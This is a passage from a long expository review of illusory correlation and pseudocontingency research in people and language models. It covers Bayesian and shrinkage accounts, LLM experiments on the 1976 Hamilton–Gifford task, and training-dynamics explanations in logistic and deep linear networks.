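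In Van Rooy's experiment, the rule does well with the puzzling group D, whose two members did nothing wrong. It gives 3/4 for two good behaviours out of two, and random forgetting lowers this to 0.61, almost exactly the 0.62 in people's answers. The rule also fits Fiedler and Armbruster's finding that splitting groups into subgroups strengthened the illusion, as one would expect if smaller samples are the cause.

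### The reply from Bott, Kellen and Klauer

In a reply published in 2021, Bott, Kellen and Klauer dispute both the claim that the rule is optimal and the claim that people follow it. Whether an estimate is optimal depends on how errors are counted. The rule is best on average if each error counts in proportion to its square. If all errors count equally, however small, the best estimate under the same assumptions is the sample proportion K/N, and the illusory correlation disappears.

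They also show that the rule can do worse than the sample proportion for a particular group, depending on the true rate. This objection has little force for the 1976 table. By their formula, with samples of 13 or 26, the rule has the smaller expected squared error whenever the true rate is between about 14% and 86%, and a rate near 31% is well inside that range.

The size of the effect is a bigger problem. Bott and colleagues consider a more general version of the rule, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed:

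(λ × π + K) / (λ + N)

Here π is the default value, and λ is the number of imaginary observations supporting it. Laplace's rule sets π to one half and λ to 2. If π stays at one half and λ varies, the largest gap on the 1976 table is only 0.03, which occurs when λ is about 18.

The rule also fails when the doubly rare cell is empty. For Town X it estimates good behaviour at 13/20 = 0.65 for the majority and 7/8 = 0.88 for the minority, which is the opposite of people's preference. It cannot explain estimates that cross one half, like those of the students in Padua and Barcelona. In 27 of the 49 experimental conditions that Bott and colleagues collected, people's average estimate for the minority crossed that point, meaning that they judged the generally common behaviour to be the less common one in that group. Shrinkage alone therefore cannot account for the effect in many of the cases where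 it appears. The collection includes only conditions in which an illusory correlation appeared, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the effect fails to appear.

### The Bayesian Marginal Model

Bott, Kellen and Klauer offer a different defence of people's reasoning, based on an earlier proposal by Klauer. Their Bayesian Marginal Model describes someone who knows only the table's row and column totals, called marginals, and draws the best conclusion from them. The 1976 experiment can again serve as an example.

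The reasoner starts without favouring any combination of group and behaviour. In the simplest version, it starts as if each of the four combinations had occurred once. It then learns the totals: 26 statements are about A and 13 about B, and 27 describe desirable behaviours and 12 undesirable ones.

These totals are compatible with 13 different tables, because B could have performed anywhere from none to all 12 of the undesirable behaviours. B behaves worse than A in eight of the tables, better in four and equally well in one. When totals are skewed like this, more tables link the common group with the common kind of behaviour than with the rare kind. The model weights each table by how well it fits the starting belief. In the simplest version, all 13 tables receive the same weight, so on average each group performs six of the 12 undesirable behaviours.

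Next, the reasoner adds the imagined cases to the counts in each table and combines the results. The proportion of undesirable behaviour is then 7/28 = 0.25 for the majority and 7/15 = 0.47 for the minority. Bott and colleagues model a person's answer as one possibility drawn at random from this weighted set, so answers vary between people.

Someone with a stronger starting belief needs more evidence to abandon it. With five imagined cases in each cell instead of one, the tables closest to an even distribution count for more, and the model's average estimates come out near those of the participants:

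| Share of undesirable behaviour, 1976 | Majority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the statements | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| In participants' answers | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Rule of Succession | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Rule with 80% forgetting | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Marginal model, one imagined case per cell | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Marginal model, five imagined cases per cell | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

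The good match in the last row is not strong evidence for the model, since the number five was a free parameter and the participants' gap may be partly due to chance. Better evidence is that the model also handles the cases where the Rule of Succession fails. In Town X, its simplest version estimates good behaviour at 0.80 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority, so it favours the majority as people do. With less than one imagined case per cell, the most lopsided tables get more weight, and the minority's average can fall below 0.50.

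The model also predicts that estimates for the two groups will be negatively related across people, because a person who assigns more of a fixed number of bad acts to one group has fewer left for the other. Under the Rule of Succession, the reasoner judges each group separately, so the estimates should be unrelated. Bott and colleagues found a negative relation in existing data. This favours the model over the rule, though any process in which people divide a known total between two groups would produce the same pattern.

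A reasoner who has only the totals can hardly do better than this, but the participants also saw which group each behaviour belonged to, and the model does not use that information. The model therefore justifies their conclusion only if they could not remember or use the combinations. Bott and colleagues suggest only that people's reasoning may approximate these calculations, not that people carry them out in their heads.

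### People differ in how much they rely on totals

Averages over many participants can conceal people who read the evidence correctly. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability in pseudocontingencies* (Kaan, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment to find out how many people do. In the experiment, 156 psychology students saw health and taste ratings of meals. In two of the three conditions, the totals for each rating suggested one relationship between health and taste, but the combinations of ratings showed the opposite.

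Their model treats a person's belief as a mixture:

belief = (1 − β) × φ + β × ψ

Here φ is the actual contingency and ψ is the link that the totals suggest. To calculate ψ, multiply the two base rates' distances from one half, then multiply the result by four. A person with β = 0 relies only on the combinations, and a person with β = 1 relies only on the totals.

When Kaan and colleagues fitted a single β to everyone in a condition, they got 0.92 and 0.86 for the two misleading conditions. When they fitted β to each student separately, the median was 0.64 in both. To see the effect of this difference, suppose that three quarters of the meals are healthy and three quarters are tasty, so that ψ is 0.25, and that φ is −0.33. Someone with β = 0.92 would believe in a positive link of about 0.20, but someone with β = 0.64 would see almost no link (0.04).

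Many students clustered near complete reliance on the totals, so the individual results do not undermine the pseudocontingency account, but they do suggest that earlier studies overstated how uniformly people behave. The individual values may be quite noisy, however. They reproduced the spread of beliefs in the original experiment about twice as well as the single value did, but predicted average beliefs less accurately in a second experiment with 134 participants.

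### What "rational" excuses

People in these experiments answer two kinds of question, and the argument that their answers are rational applies to only one. One kind is about the statements themselves, such as how many of those about a group were negative. In the 1976 experiment, the correct answer was 31% for both groups, and any other answer is a mistake, even if an understandable one. Costello and Watts themselves say that the Rule of Succession does not apply to such questions. The other kind is about how likeable a group is. People may answer it by judging the group's members in general, in which case rating the groups differently can be reasonable.

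Even then, shrinkage produces a difference between the groups only if the reasoner's default differs from the rate the groups share. The rule pulls the estimates for both groups toward 50%, on the assumption that nothing else is known. But someone who has read 39 statements knows that 31% of the behaviour was undesirable overall. With a default of 31%, Carnap's formula gives 31% for both groups, no matter how strong the pull is. For an unfamiliar group of people, the rate at which people generally behave undesirably seems a better default than 50%.

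A reasonable estimate should also include its uncertainty. Under the rule's assumptions, the uncertainty about the minority's true rate in the 1976 table is about 12 percentage points (one standard deviation), roughly ten times the gap that the rule produces between the groups. Given that uncertainty, the gap is too small to justify treating members of the two groups differently.

Small errors of this kind would matter more if everyone made them in the same direction, and Costello and Watts show why that could happen. In a population where 20% of people belong to a minority and a quarter of each group has some rare trait, the most likely sample of 20 people contains 16 majority members, four of whom have the trait, and four minority members, one of whom has it. The rule then gives 5/18 = 0.28 for the majority and 2/6 = 0.33 for the minority. People who applied it to typical samples would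 therefore tend to share the false belief that the trait is more common in the minority, even though their reasoning was sound by the rule's standards.

Costello and Watts do not think this justifies keeping the belief. They argue that someone who understands that small samples distort estimates should deliberately look for more evidence about the minority until the two samples are equally informative. They point to a review of 515 studies, 94% of which found less prejudice among people who had more contact with the group in question. This result would be expected if larger samples corrected the estimate, but prejudiced people may also avoid contact, and contact can change attitudes for reasons unrelated to sample size.

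## Do language models see links in neutral statements?

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Hamilton and Gifford's 1976 table to nine language models and 100 people. The models picked the larger group far more often than the people did, and Mai and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to illusory patterns than humans. It is harder to establish whether these choices are mistakes, and whether they resemble the mistakes people make.

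### Choosing a teammate and a stock

In the community task, the groups consist of forest animals. Participants read 39 statements, for example that a squirrel from Group A shared his winter nuts with an elderly turtle. The statements describe 18 good and eight bad acts by Group A, and nine good and four bad acts by Group B. Participants then say which group they would like a teammate from. The instructions tell them to rely on their general impression and that there is no right or wrong answer.

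The investment task has 36 statements about two companies. One company gets 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements, and the other gets 8 favourable and 4 unfavourable. Participants say which company's stock they would buy. Each model did each task 100 times, with the statements in a new order each time.

The score is one half minus the share of answers that pick the smaller group or company. It is 0 if the answers are evenly split and 0.5 if they all pick the larger one.

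| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% |
| Average of the models | 15% | 31% |

All nine models favoured the larger community by more than chance would explain, and six favoured the larger company. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt weakened this tendency. On average, the models then chose the smaller community about 26% of the time and the smaller company about 34% of the time, still less often than people did.

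The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. A hundred answers from one model are more like one person answering 100 times than like 100 people answering once. A model that slightly favors A may give the same answer nearly every time, so the 15% shows how consistent the preference is, not how strong. The 46% among people was not significantly different from an even split, but with 99 valid answers the standard error is five percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a preference as small as the one Van Dessel and colleagues measured.

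### Is an even split the right baseline?

Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral result because both groups behave well at the same rate. But someone choosing a teammate has to predict how a new member of the group will behave, and for predictions the size of the sample can matter. The Rule of Succession, which assumes that every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, gives these expected rates of good behaviour:

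Group A: (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 19/28 = 0.679

Group B: (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 10/15 = 0.667

For the companies, the expected rates of good news are 17/26 = 0.654 and 9/14 = 0.643. The differences are tiny, but a forced choice can't show that a preference is slight. An ideal reasoner with this starting belief would pick the larger option every time and score 0.5, the same as a model with the worst possible illusion.

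Other starting beliefs lead to the same choice. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes the statistician Harold Jeffreys's alternative, which in effect adds half a case of each kind instead of a whole one. It gives 0.685 for A and 0.679 for B. A reasoner would be indifferent if it used the raw proportions, or if its default were the overall rate of 69%. Even then, always picking A would be as sensible as choosing at random.

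Some evidence suggests that language models make predictions in roughly this way. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that after models saw examples of coin flips, their predictions changed approximately as Bayes' theorem requires, and that most of the remaining error came from poor starting beliefs. A preference for the larger group in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence of an illusion.

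### Three controls

Mai and colleagues also ran three variations with four of the models, and these are more informative. The table shows the results for the community task. In the "equal size" column, each figure is for the group that was smaller in the main experiment.

| | Smaller group, equal rates (main experiment) | Equal size, equal rates | Smaller group, with the higher rate | Lower-rate group, equal size |
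|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 41% | 31% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 48% | 35% | 39% |

The equal-size control cut the larger group to 13 statements. The answers moved much closer to an even split, though the two GPT models still leaned somewhat toward A. The names of the groups and the content of the statements therefore cannot explain most of the effect. The content was worth checking because the good acts are not equally good. In the published prompt, one animal from A stays up late to comfort a sad hedgehog, while one from B attends a lecture on water lilies.

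In another control, the larger group behaved slightly worse, with 16 good and 8 bad acts against the smaller group's 9 and 4. Here the Rule of Succession gives the smaller group a higher probability of good behaviour, 10/15 = 0.667 against 17/26 = 0.654. All four models still chose the larger group more often. So did three of the four in the investment task, where the counts were 14 and 8 against 8 and 4. An ideal reasoner with a uniform starting belief would not do this, so these results are better evidence of an error than the main experiment.

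The margin is small, though. The larger group would come out ahead again if the rule's default of one half had the weight of six imaginary cases instead of two, and the larger company in the investment task would come out ahead if it had the weight of more than eight. The models' leanings in the equal-size control also account for part of the result. Compared with that control, the smaller group's share fell by 10 to 24 percentage points in the community task but by only two to eight points in the investment task, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

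The remaining control kept the groups the same size but made one clearly worse, with seven good acts out of 13 (54%) against nine out of 13 (69%). The models mostly chose the better group, so they can use proportions. But group size had affected their choices at least as much in the main experiment. Llama and Qwen, which had no clear preference when size and rate were equal, chose the smaller group 17% and 32% of the time in that experiment. In this control, they chose the worse group 20% and 39% of the time.

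This is hard to justify as careful inference. Under the Rule of Succession, the difference in rates changes the estimate by 0.13, while the difference in sample size changes it by only 0.01. Sample size would matter more only if the default of one half had the weight of more than 104 imaginary cases, far more than the 39 real ones. A starting belief that strong is possible but hardly reasonable for unfamiliar groups of animals. The investment results are less consistent, and GPT-5.2 responded more to the rates than to the number of statements.

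### A preference for the larger group, or a link with good behaviour?

Hamilton and Gifford could rule out a preference for the more familiar group, because people favoured the smaller one when most behaviour was bad. Mai and colleagues used only sets in which most statements were favourable, so a model could have given the same answers by favouring whichever group appeared more often, or by counting good acts and ignoring bad ones, without linking either group to any kind of behaviour. They also did not ask the models to estimate how often each group behaved well, so it is unclear whether the models would have misjudged the rates.

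The models' explanations suggest that many did respond to the number of good statements. In the investment task, Llama added up a company's good points in 45% of its explanations. In the community task, 48% of Llama's explanations and 42% of Gemma's were based on an overall impression, for instance that one group "seems to have more positive and helpful examples". Such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning often omitted the cues that had changed their answers.

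### Looking inside the models

Mai and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside three small open models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can label a feature, for example as "harmful behaviour", by looking at the words that activate it most.

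Mai and colleagues compared the models' activity with and without a reminder to label each statement, calculate the proportions and ignore the totals. The reminder raised the share of answers choosing the smaller community from 17% to 25% in Llama, from 11% to 24% in Gemma and from 28% to 50% in DeepSeek. In all three models, features for bad behaviour became 9% to 17% more active, and the ratio of good-behaviour to bad-behaviour activity fell. They infer that the models had originally given too much weight to frequent good behaviour.

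The evidence for this is modest. The ratio was above 2 in all three models, but the statements describe 27 good acts and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25. The reminder also contains words such as "harmful" and "careless", which might activate the features for bad behaviour regardless of how the model represented the groups. A neutral reminder of about the same length had smaller or inconsistent effects, but it did not contain those words.

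Mai and colleagues then used steering, a technique that changes a model's internal activity directly. While a model wrote its answer, they pushed its activity in the direction of the ten features that the reminder had changed most. The smaller community's share rose from 17% to 35% in Llama, from 11% to 32% in Gemma and from 28% to 57% in DeepSeek.

Steering Llama with ten randomly picked features also raised the share, to 29%. This increase was two thirds of the original effect, and the gap between 29% and 35% is within the margin of error. Steering in the opposite direction should have strengthened the preference for the larger group, but it left the share at 19% and made 37 of 100 answers unusable. Steering can change the choice, but these results do not show that the ten chosen features caused the change.

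### Beliefs and imitation from training

A preference for the larger group could also come from the models' training data. Large, stable companies get more press coverage than small ones, so a model may have learned to rate a company higher when it appears in more reports. The equal-size control cannot rule this out, because it removes the difference in coverage that would trigger this association. If so, the model applied an association from its training data rather than forming a new one from the statements.

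The models may also imitate people. Hamilton and Gifford's experiment is a standard example in psychology teaching, and the community task reuses its counts and its labels, A and B. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and a larger version of Qwen2.5 copy human behaviour described in a prompt. In one experiment, the prompt described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and stated that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't suggest that people like Tenits better, since 12 is more than 11. Both models still became more likely to choose a sure payment if it was in Tenits, and the effect reversed when the prompt swapped the names.

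They also studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They measured it with a number that is 1 when losses and gains count equally. GPT-4o averaged about 1.2 after reading about an experiment with loss-averse participants, and 1.07 after reading about participants who sought gains. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no significant difference. This is some evidence that GPT-4o did not choose the larger group in Mai and colleagues' study by weighing sample sizes carefully.

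The models copied the behaviour even when it was labelled a bias. GPT-4o's own loss aversion was 1.79 when the prompt contained the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people (1.96). It was 1.04 with an abstract that reported almost none (1.07), and 1.09 without any abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers on human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. However, their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may explain some of the copying.

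In these experiments the human behaviour was in the prompt, whereas Mai and colleagues' prompts did not mention how people respond. Imitation could explain their results only if the models recalled such studies from training. The different counts in the controls and the investment task make it less likely that the models simply recognized the 1976 table, but the models could still have learned more generally how participants in such experiments tend to answer.

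### Causal illusions

Researchers have also tested whether models infer that a treatment works from data in which it makes no difference. Psychologists call this mistake a causal illusion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each with records of 20 to 100 patients. The records showed who had received a treatment and who had recovered. In each scenario, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment. Three models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "quite effective". They had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out their reasoning.

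The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never gave the correct answer of 0, while Claude gave it in 4.6% of cases and Gemini in 20.5%. The models rated invented medicines such as "Glimber" at least as highly as real ones, so knowledge of real drugs is unlikely to explain the ratings above 0.

Uncertainty about the true recovery rates could justify a rating slightly above 0. Suppose that 16 of 20 patients recover with the treatment and 16 of 20 without it, and that every recovery rate was equally likely beforehand. If the scale measures extra recoveries in percentage points and harm counts as 0, the expected rating is about 5, far below both 33 and 76.

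The format may have inflated the ratings. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and the correct answer here was at one end. A model may also have rated the share of treated patients who recovered, without comparing them with the untreated patients. In the scenario that Carro and colleagues print in full, that share was 13 of 16, or 81%, which is close to GPT-4o mini's average rating.

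People make the same mistake. In *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes* (Blanco, Gómez-Fortes and Matute, 2018), participants saw 40 cases in which a government had or had not acted. Success indicators changed 80% of the time whether or not it had acted. Average ratings of the government's influence ranged from 51 to 70 out of 100, lower than GPT-4o mini's but higher than the other two models'. The comparison is rough because the participants saw one case at a time and had political views about the governments, while the models read a list. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* reports that format matters for people as well.

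Mai and colleagues' third task tested causal judgments without any counts. In one of its two stories, an employee notices a burst of emails between the boss and a coworker, and is refused a promotion the next day. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain", people rated the connection between such events 4.3 on average, and the models rated it 5.4. Four of the models also read versions in which the order of events was evidence against a connection, and their ratings fell to about 2.6, so they were sensitive to the evidence. Whether 5.4 is too high is debatable, because the timing of the emails is arguably weak evidence of a connection.

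### Do better models make fewer mistakes?

Experiments on other kinds of bias have had mixed results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models ten questions that tend to lead people to false beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small but newer Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. The questions come from well-known psychology experiments, so the larger models may have memorized some of the answers.

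Kraishan tested models for six biases in business decisions, but not for illusory correlation. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than versions that did not, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce their biases. Telling models to restate the numbers first seemed to work better. With that instruction, anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, fell on all five test questions, though with so few questions the result just missed statistical significance.

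Mai and colleagues found that newer models were not consistently better. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o chose the smaller company in 21% of its answers, GPT-5 in 9% and GPT-5.2 in 43%. GPT-5.2 gave the same 43% when the companies had equal numbers of statements, so it showed no sign of favouring the larger company for its size. In the community task, however, it chose the smaller group only 12% of the time. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and there seem to be no published tests of this kind on newer models.

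## Can training create a link that the data do not contain?

With a language model, it is hard to tell whether a preference for one group comes from the prompt or from earlier training. A model small enough to calculate by hand avoids this problem because it can start with no knowledge. If it then predicts better behaviour from one group after training on zero-contingency data, the training must have created the difference.

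### One step of training on the 1976 table

Suppose a logistic model has one weight for Hamilton and Gifford's majority group and one for their minority group. The model uses the formula 1 / (1 + e^−w) to turn each weight w into the probability that a behaviour by that group is desirable. Both weights start at zero, so both probabilities start at 50%. The training data are the 39 statements from the 1976 study, 26 about the majority and 13 about the minority.

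The usual loss for a logistic model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, averaged over all the statements. One step of gradient descent on this loss changes each weight by

step size × group's share of the statements × (actual rate − predicted rate)

The actual rate of good behaviour is 0.692 for both groups. With a step size of 1, the weights become

Majority: 26/39 × (0.692 − 0.5) = 0.128

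Minority: 13/39 × (0.692 − 0.5) = 0.064

The model now predicts good behaviour 53.2% of the time for the majority and 51.6% of the time for the minority. It was equally wrong about both groups, but the majority's correction was twice as large because twice as many statements contributed to it. Further steps first widen the gap and then close it:

| Steps | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
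| 1 | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 65.6% |
| 40 | 69.2% | 68.4% |

The gap peaks at about five percentage points after eight steps. With enough training, both predictions reach 69.2%. If most behaviour were bad, the same process would temporarily make the minority look better, as it did to the participants in Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment.

Engineers often stop training early because a model that fits its training data too closely tends to do worse on new data. Here, stopping early would preserve whatever gap existed at that point.

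A penalty on large weights, another common precaution, can make the gap permanent. Suppose the loss also includes 0.05 times the sum of the two squared weights. Training then settles at 61.9% for the majority and 58.7% for the minority, and more steps do not change these figures. Ten times as many statements in the same proportions would not change them either, because the loss is an average and would stay the same. The gap would shrink only if the engineer weakened the penalty, as engineers often do when they have more data.

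The permanent gap disappears if the model has a third weight, called an intercept, that counts toward the prediction for both groups, and the penalty applies only to the two group weights. With the intercept at 0.811, which corresponds to 69.2%, and both group weights at zero, the model fits the data as well as possible and incurs no penalty, so training ends there.

Even with an intercept, a gap between the two groups' predictions appears before training converges. After one step from zero, the predictions are 57.9% and 56.4%. If the intercept starts at 0.811, no gap appears, because there is no error to correct in either group. As with Carnap's formula, unequal group sizes cause a gap only when the default differs from the shared rate.

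### Do people need more practice?

Psychologists proposed a similar explanation for the human effect. *A Recurrent Connectionist Model of Group Biases* (Van Rooy, Van Overwalle and colleagues, 2003) simulates the effect in a small neural network with one unit for each group, one for good behaviour, one for bad behaviour and one for each specific act. All connections start at zero. After each statement, the learning rule adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between the network's prediction and the behaviour described in the statement, by 15% in these simulations.

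A stripped-down version with only the connections from groups to good and bad behaviour shows what happens. Two thirds of the statements about each group are good, so the connection to good behaviour should end up about 0.33 stronger than the connection to bad behaviour. After n statements in random order, the average difference is

0.33 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)

This gives 0.29 after 12 statements about the majority and 0.21 after six about the minority. Van Rooy and colleagues ran their full network on the same numbers of statements in 50 random orders, and it evaluated the majority more favourably. They pointed out that the advantage would disappear if both groups were large enough.

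Van Rooy and colleagues' network also forms stronger connections between specific acts and the minority, because the general connections to that group are weaker and leave more for the specific ones to account for. They took this to explain people's better memory for the minority's behaviour, but experiments that separated memory from guessing found no such advantage.

Slower learning about the minority also does not explain why people tended to favour the majority in Bott's Town X, where only the majority behaved badly. When trained on the Town X counts, the logistic model has equal weights for the two groups after one step and a higher weight for the minority after that.

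If the human effect is just incomplete learning, it should disappear with practice. In 2011, Murphy and colleagues reported that their participants showed no illusory correlation at first, then developed one, and lost it as they saw more examples. The logistic model's predictions change in the same way.

Other experiments have found that the effect lasts. In *Pseudocontingencies* (Kutzner, 2009), participants saw up to 320 behaviours, 240 by a majority group and 80 by a minority group. Three quarters of each group's behaviours were good, but participants still rated the majority higher. When most behaviours were bad, they rated the minority higher. *A robust classic* (Kutzner, Vogel and colleagues, 2011) reports that the effect survived even when participants had to predict the behaviours and received rewards and punishments for their predictions.

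Kutzner also tested whether people would give up money because of such a link. Participants heard either a common tone or a rare one, then pressed one of two keys. One key was correct 75% of the time, whichever tone they had heard, and each answer won or lost three cents. They would have earned most by always choosing that key, but after 160 or 320 trials they chose it more often when they heard the common tone than when they heard the rare one. In one experiment this difference was no smaller in the second half than in the first, so learning seemed to have levelled off.

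The longest test used 1,500 pairs of symbols and tones. In *Illusory correlations on the long run*, Weigl reports that people still overestimated how often the rare symbol came with the rare tone.

Repeated requests for judgments may explain why Murphy and colleagues got a different result. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019) gave 150 students records of patients, three quarters of whom recovered whether or not they had taken an invented drug. Half of the students first rated the drug after 48 patients, and the other half after 288. There was moderate evidence that the longer training made no difference. But the students who gave their first rating after 48 patients then saw the other 240, rating the drug again after every 48, and their illusion that the drug worked weakened. Murphy and colleagues had asked for judgments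 every few trials, while Kutzner and colleagues had asked for explicit ratings only at the end. People who have to judge repeatedly may pay more attention to the comparison between groups.

Incomplete learning can thus produce a temporary illusion, but something else seems to sustain it in people. Kutzner and colleagues favour noise as the explanation: people lose some of the information at random, no matter how much they see. Consistent with this, Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) strengthened the illusion by giving participants a demanding second task. A constant loss of information would act like the weight penalty in the logistic model, which pulls the estimates toward the default even with unlimited data.

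### Why deep networks can overshoot

The logistic model approaches the right answer from one side. Networks with more than one layer of weights can also learn something false and then unlearn it, even when every item is equally frequent. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) proved this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one table of weights and the result by another. A shallow linear network, which has only one table, can represent the same relationships between inputs and outputs but learns them differently.

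The theory breaks the training data down into patterns, each linking a set of items with a set of properties. In data about living things, for example, one pattern separates animals from plants and a weaker one separates birds from fish. Let s be a pattern's strength in the data and a the strength that the network has learned so far. Saxe and colleagues' solutions correspond to these rates of learning:

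Shallow: τ × da/dt = s − a

Deep: τ × da/dt = 2a × (s − a)

Time t counts passes through the training data, and τ is a constant that is smaller when the learning rate is higher. The deep network's equation has an extra a because each layer's change depends on the size of the other layer's weights. When both layers' weights are tiny, they barely change at first, then learning speeds up, earlier for strong patterns.

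If a starts at a small value ε, the time until it comes within ε of s is approximately

Deep: t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

Shallow: t = τ × ln(s/ε)

In the shallow network, a pattern's strength affects its learning time only logarithmically, so the network learns all patterns at nearly the same time. In the deep network, halving a pattern's strength roughly doubles the time the network takes to learn it.

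Saxe and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a deep network that learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. For a while, its output indicates that the salmon can fly. A version with only the two animals is simple enough to calculate. Both animals move, only the canary flies, and only the salmon swims. The stronger of the two patterns in these data (s = 1.73) describes what the animals have in common, and by itself it would give each of them a value of one half for flying and for swimming. The weaker pattern (s = 1) describes how they differ, and it adds one half to the canary's value for flying and subtracts one half from the salmon's.

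With ε = 0.001, the deep network needs about 4.3τ to learn the common pattern and 6.9τ to learn the difference. At 2.8τ, it has learned about 90% of the first and 21% of the second. The salmon's value for flying is then

0.5 × 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.35

The network's output for whether the salmon can fly later falls back to zero, the correct value. Smaller starting weights would bring the peak closer to one half. In a shallow network that starts at zero, the two contributions grow at the same rate and always cancel, so the salmon never appears to fly. Saxe and colleagues prove that shallow networks never show such illusory correlations.

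This is consistent with the logistic example, in which a shallow model produced a temporary gap, because Saxe and colleagues use the term for a single prediction that moves away from the truth before returning to it. Each of the logistic model's predictions rises steadily towards 69.2%, and the gap exists only because one rises faster. The derivation by Saxe and colleagues also treats all items as equally frequent, which removes the cause of the gap.

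The theory implies that a network could temporarily attribute a trait to two similar groups of people when only one of them has it. The error could last a long time if the data distinguish the groups only weakly. With the same ε, a pattern with a strength of 0.1 would take about 46τ to learn.

Language models are far more complicated than deep linear networks, but they also seem to learn coarse patterns first. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that the models' predictions first reflect how common each word is, then which pairs of words occur together, and then which triples. They argue that researchers should track social biases through training in the same way instead of measuring them only at the end. They say no current theory can predict a finished model's biases from its training data.

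### When the error goes the other way

People tend to overestimate how often a minority shows a rare behaviour, but some incompletely trained models make the opposite mistake. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) reports that models too simple for their data underestimated how often the rare outcome occurred, especially for the minority.

One of Cunningham and Delany's datasets describes 48,842 people, a third of them women. In it, 11% of the women and 30% of the men earn more than $50,000. Cunningham and Delany trained a model that combines small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. A version with five trees predicted that only 6% of the women earned more than $50,000. A version with 50 trees also underestimated the share, but by less. The problem was hard to see from overall accuracy, which was 85% for the smaller model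 and 86% for the larger.

Women did earn less in these data, so the model exaggerated an existing link. Cunningham and Delany also tested a case with no link. They added an artificial group to two small datasets, one about students' knowledge and one about wholesale customers. The group made up 30% of the cases with the rare outcome and 30% of the cases without it. A neural network with a strong weight penalty still predicted too few cases of the rare outcome, but the shortfall was about the same for the artificial group as for everyone else. The shortfall became larger for the group only when they reduced the group's share of the cases with the rare outcome to 15%.

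Cunningham and Delany think the direction differs because human and machine errors have different mechanisms. Different defaults could also explain the difference. If the default in Carnap's formula has the weight of ten imaginary cases, the estimates for undesirable behaviour in the 1976 table are as follows.

| Default rate of bad behaviour | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 39% |
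| 31% (overall rate) | 31% | 31% |
| 0% | 22% | 17% |

The smaller group's estimate always moves further toward the default. A default of one half makes the rare behaviour seem more common in the smaller group, as in the human experiments, while a default of zero makes it seem less common there.

Classifiers can have a default near zero because they usually output only the more likely label. Suppose a model's only input is a person's sex, and it correctly gives every woman an 11% probability of a high income and every man 30%. With the usual cutoff of 50%, it labels nobody a high earner. It would need further information, such as education or occupation, to raise some people's probability above 50%, and a very simple model can use little of that information.

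Using labels instead of probabilities can also hide a difference between groups. After one step on the 1976 table, the logistic model gives good behaviour a probability of 53.2% for the majority and 51.6% for the minority. Both are above one half, so a classifier built on the model would label all behaviour as good. There would be no gap between the groups' labels, but every bad behaviour would be mislabelled.

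Either direction can put a minority at a disadvantage. In the 1976 experiment, the rare behaviour was bad, so overestimating it made the minority look worse. High income is rare and desirable, so a lender using the five-tree model to find high earners would overlook many of the women who qualify.

### Preferences before any training

The examples so far assumed a neutral start, but an untrained network may already strongly favour some answers. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, showed pictures of cats and dogs to networks with random weights. Networks with certain common components tended to give nearly all the pictures the same label, rather than labelling about half of them "dog". Which label a network favoured depended on its random weights.

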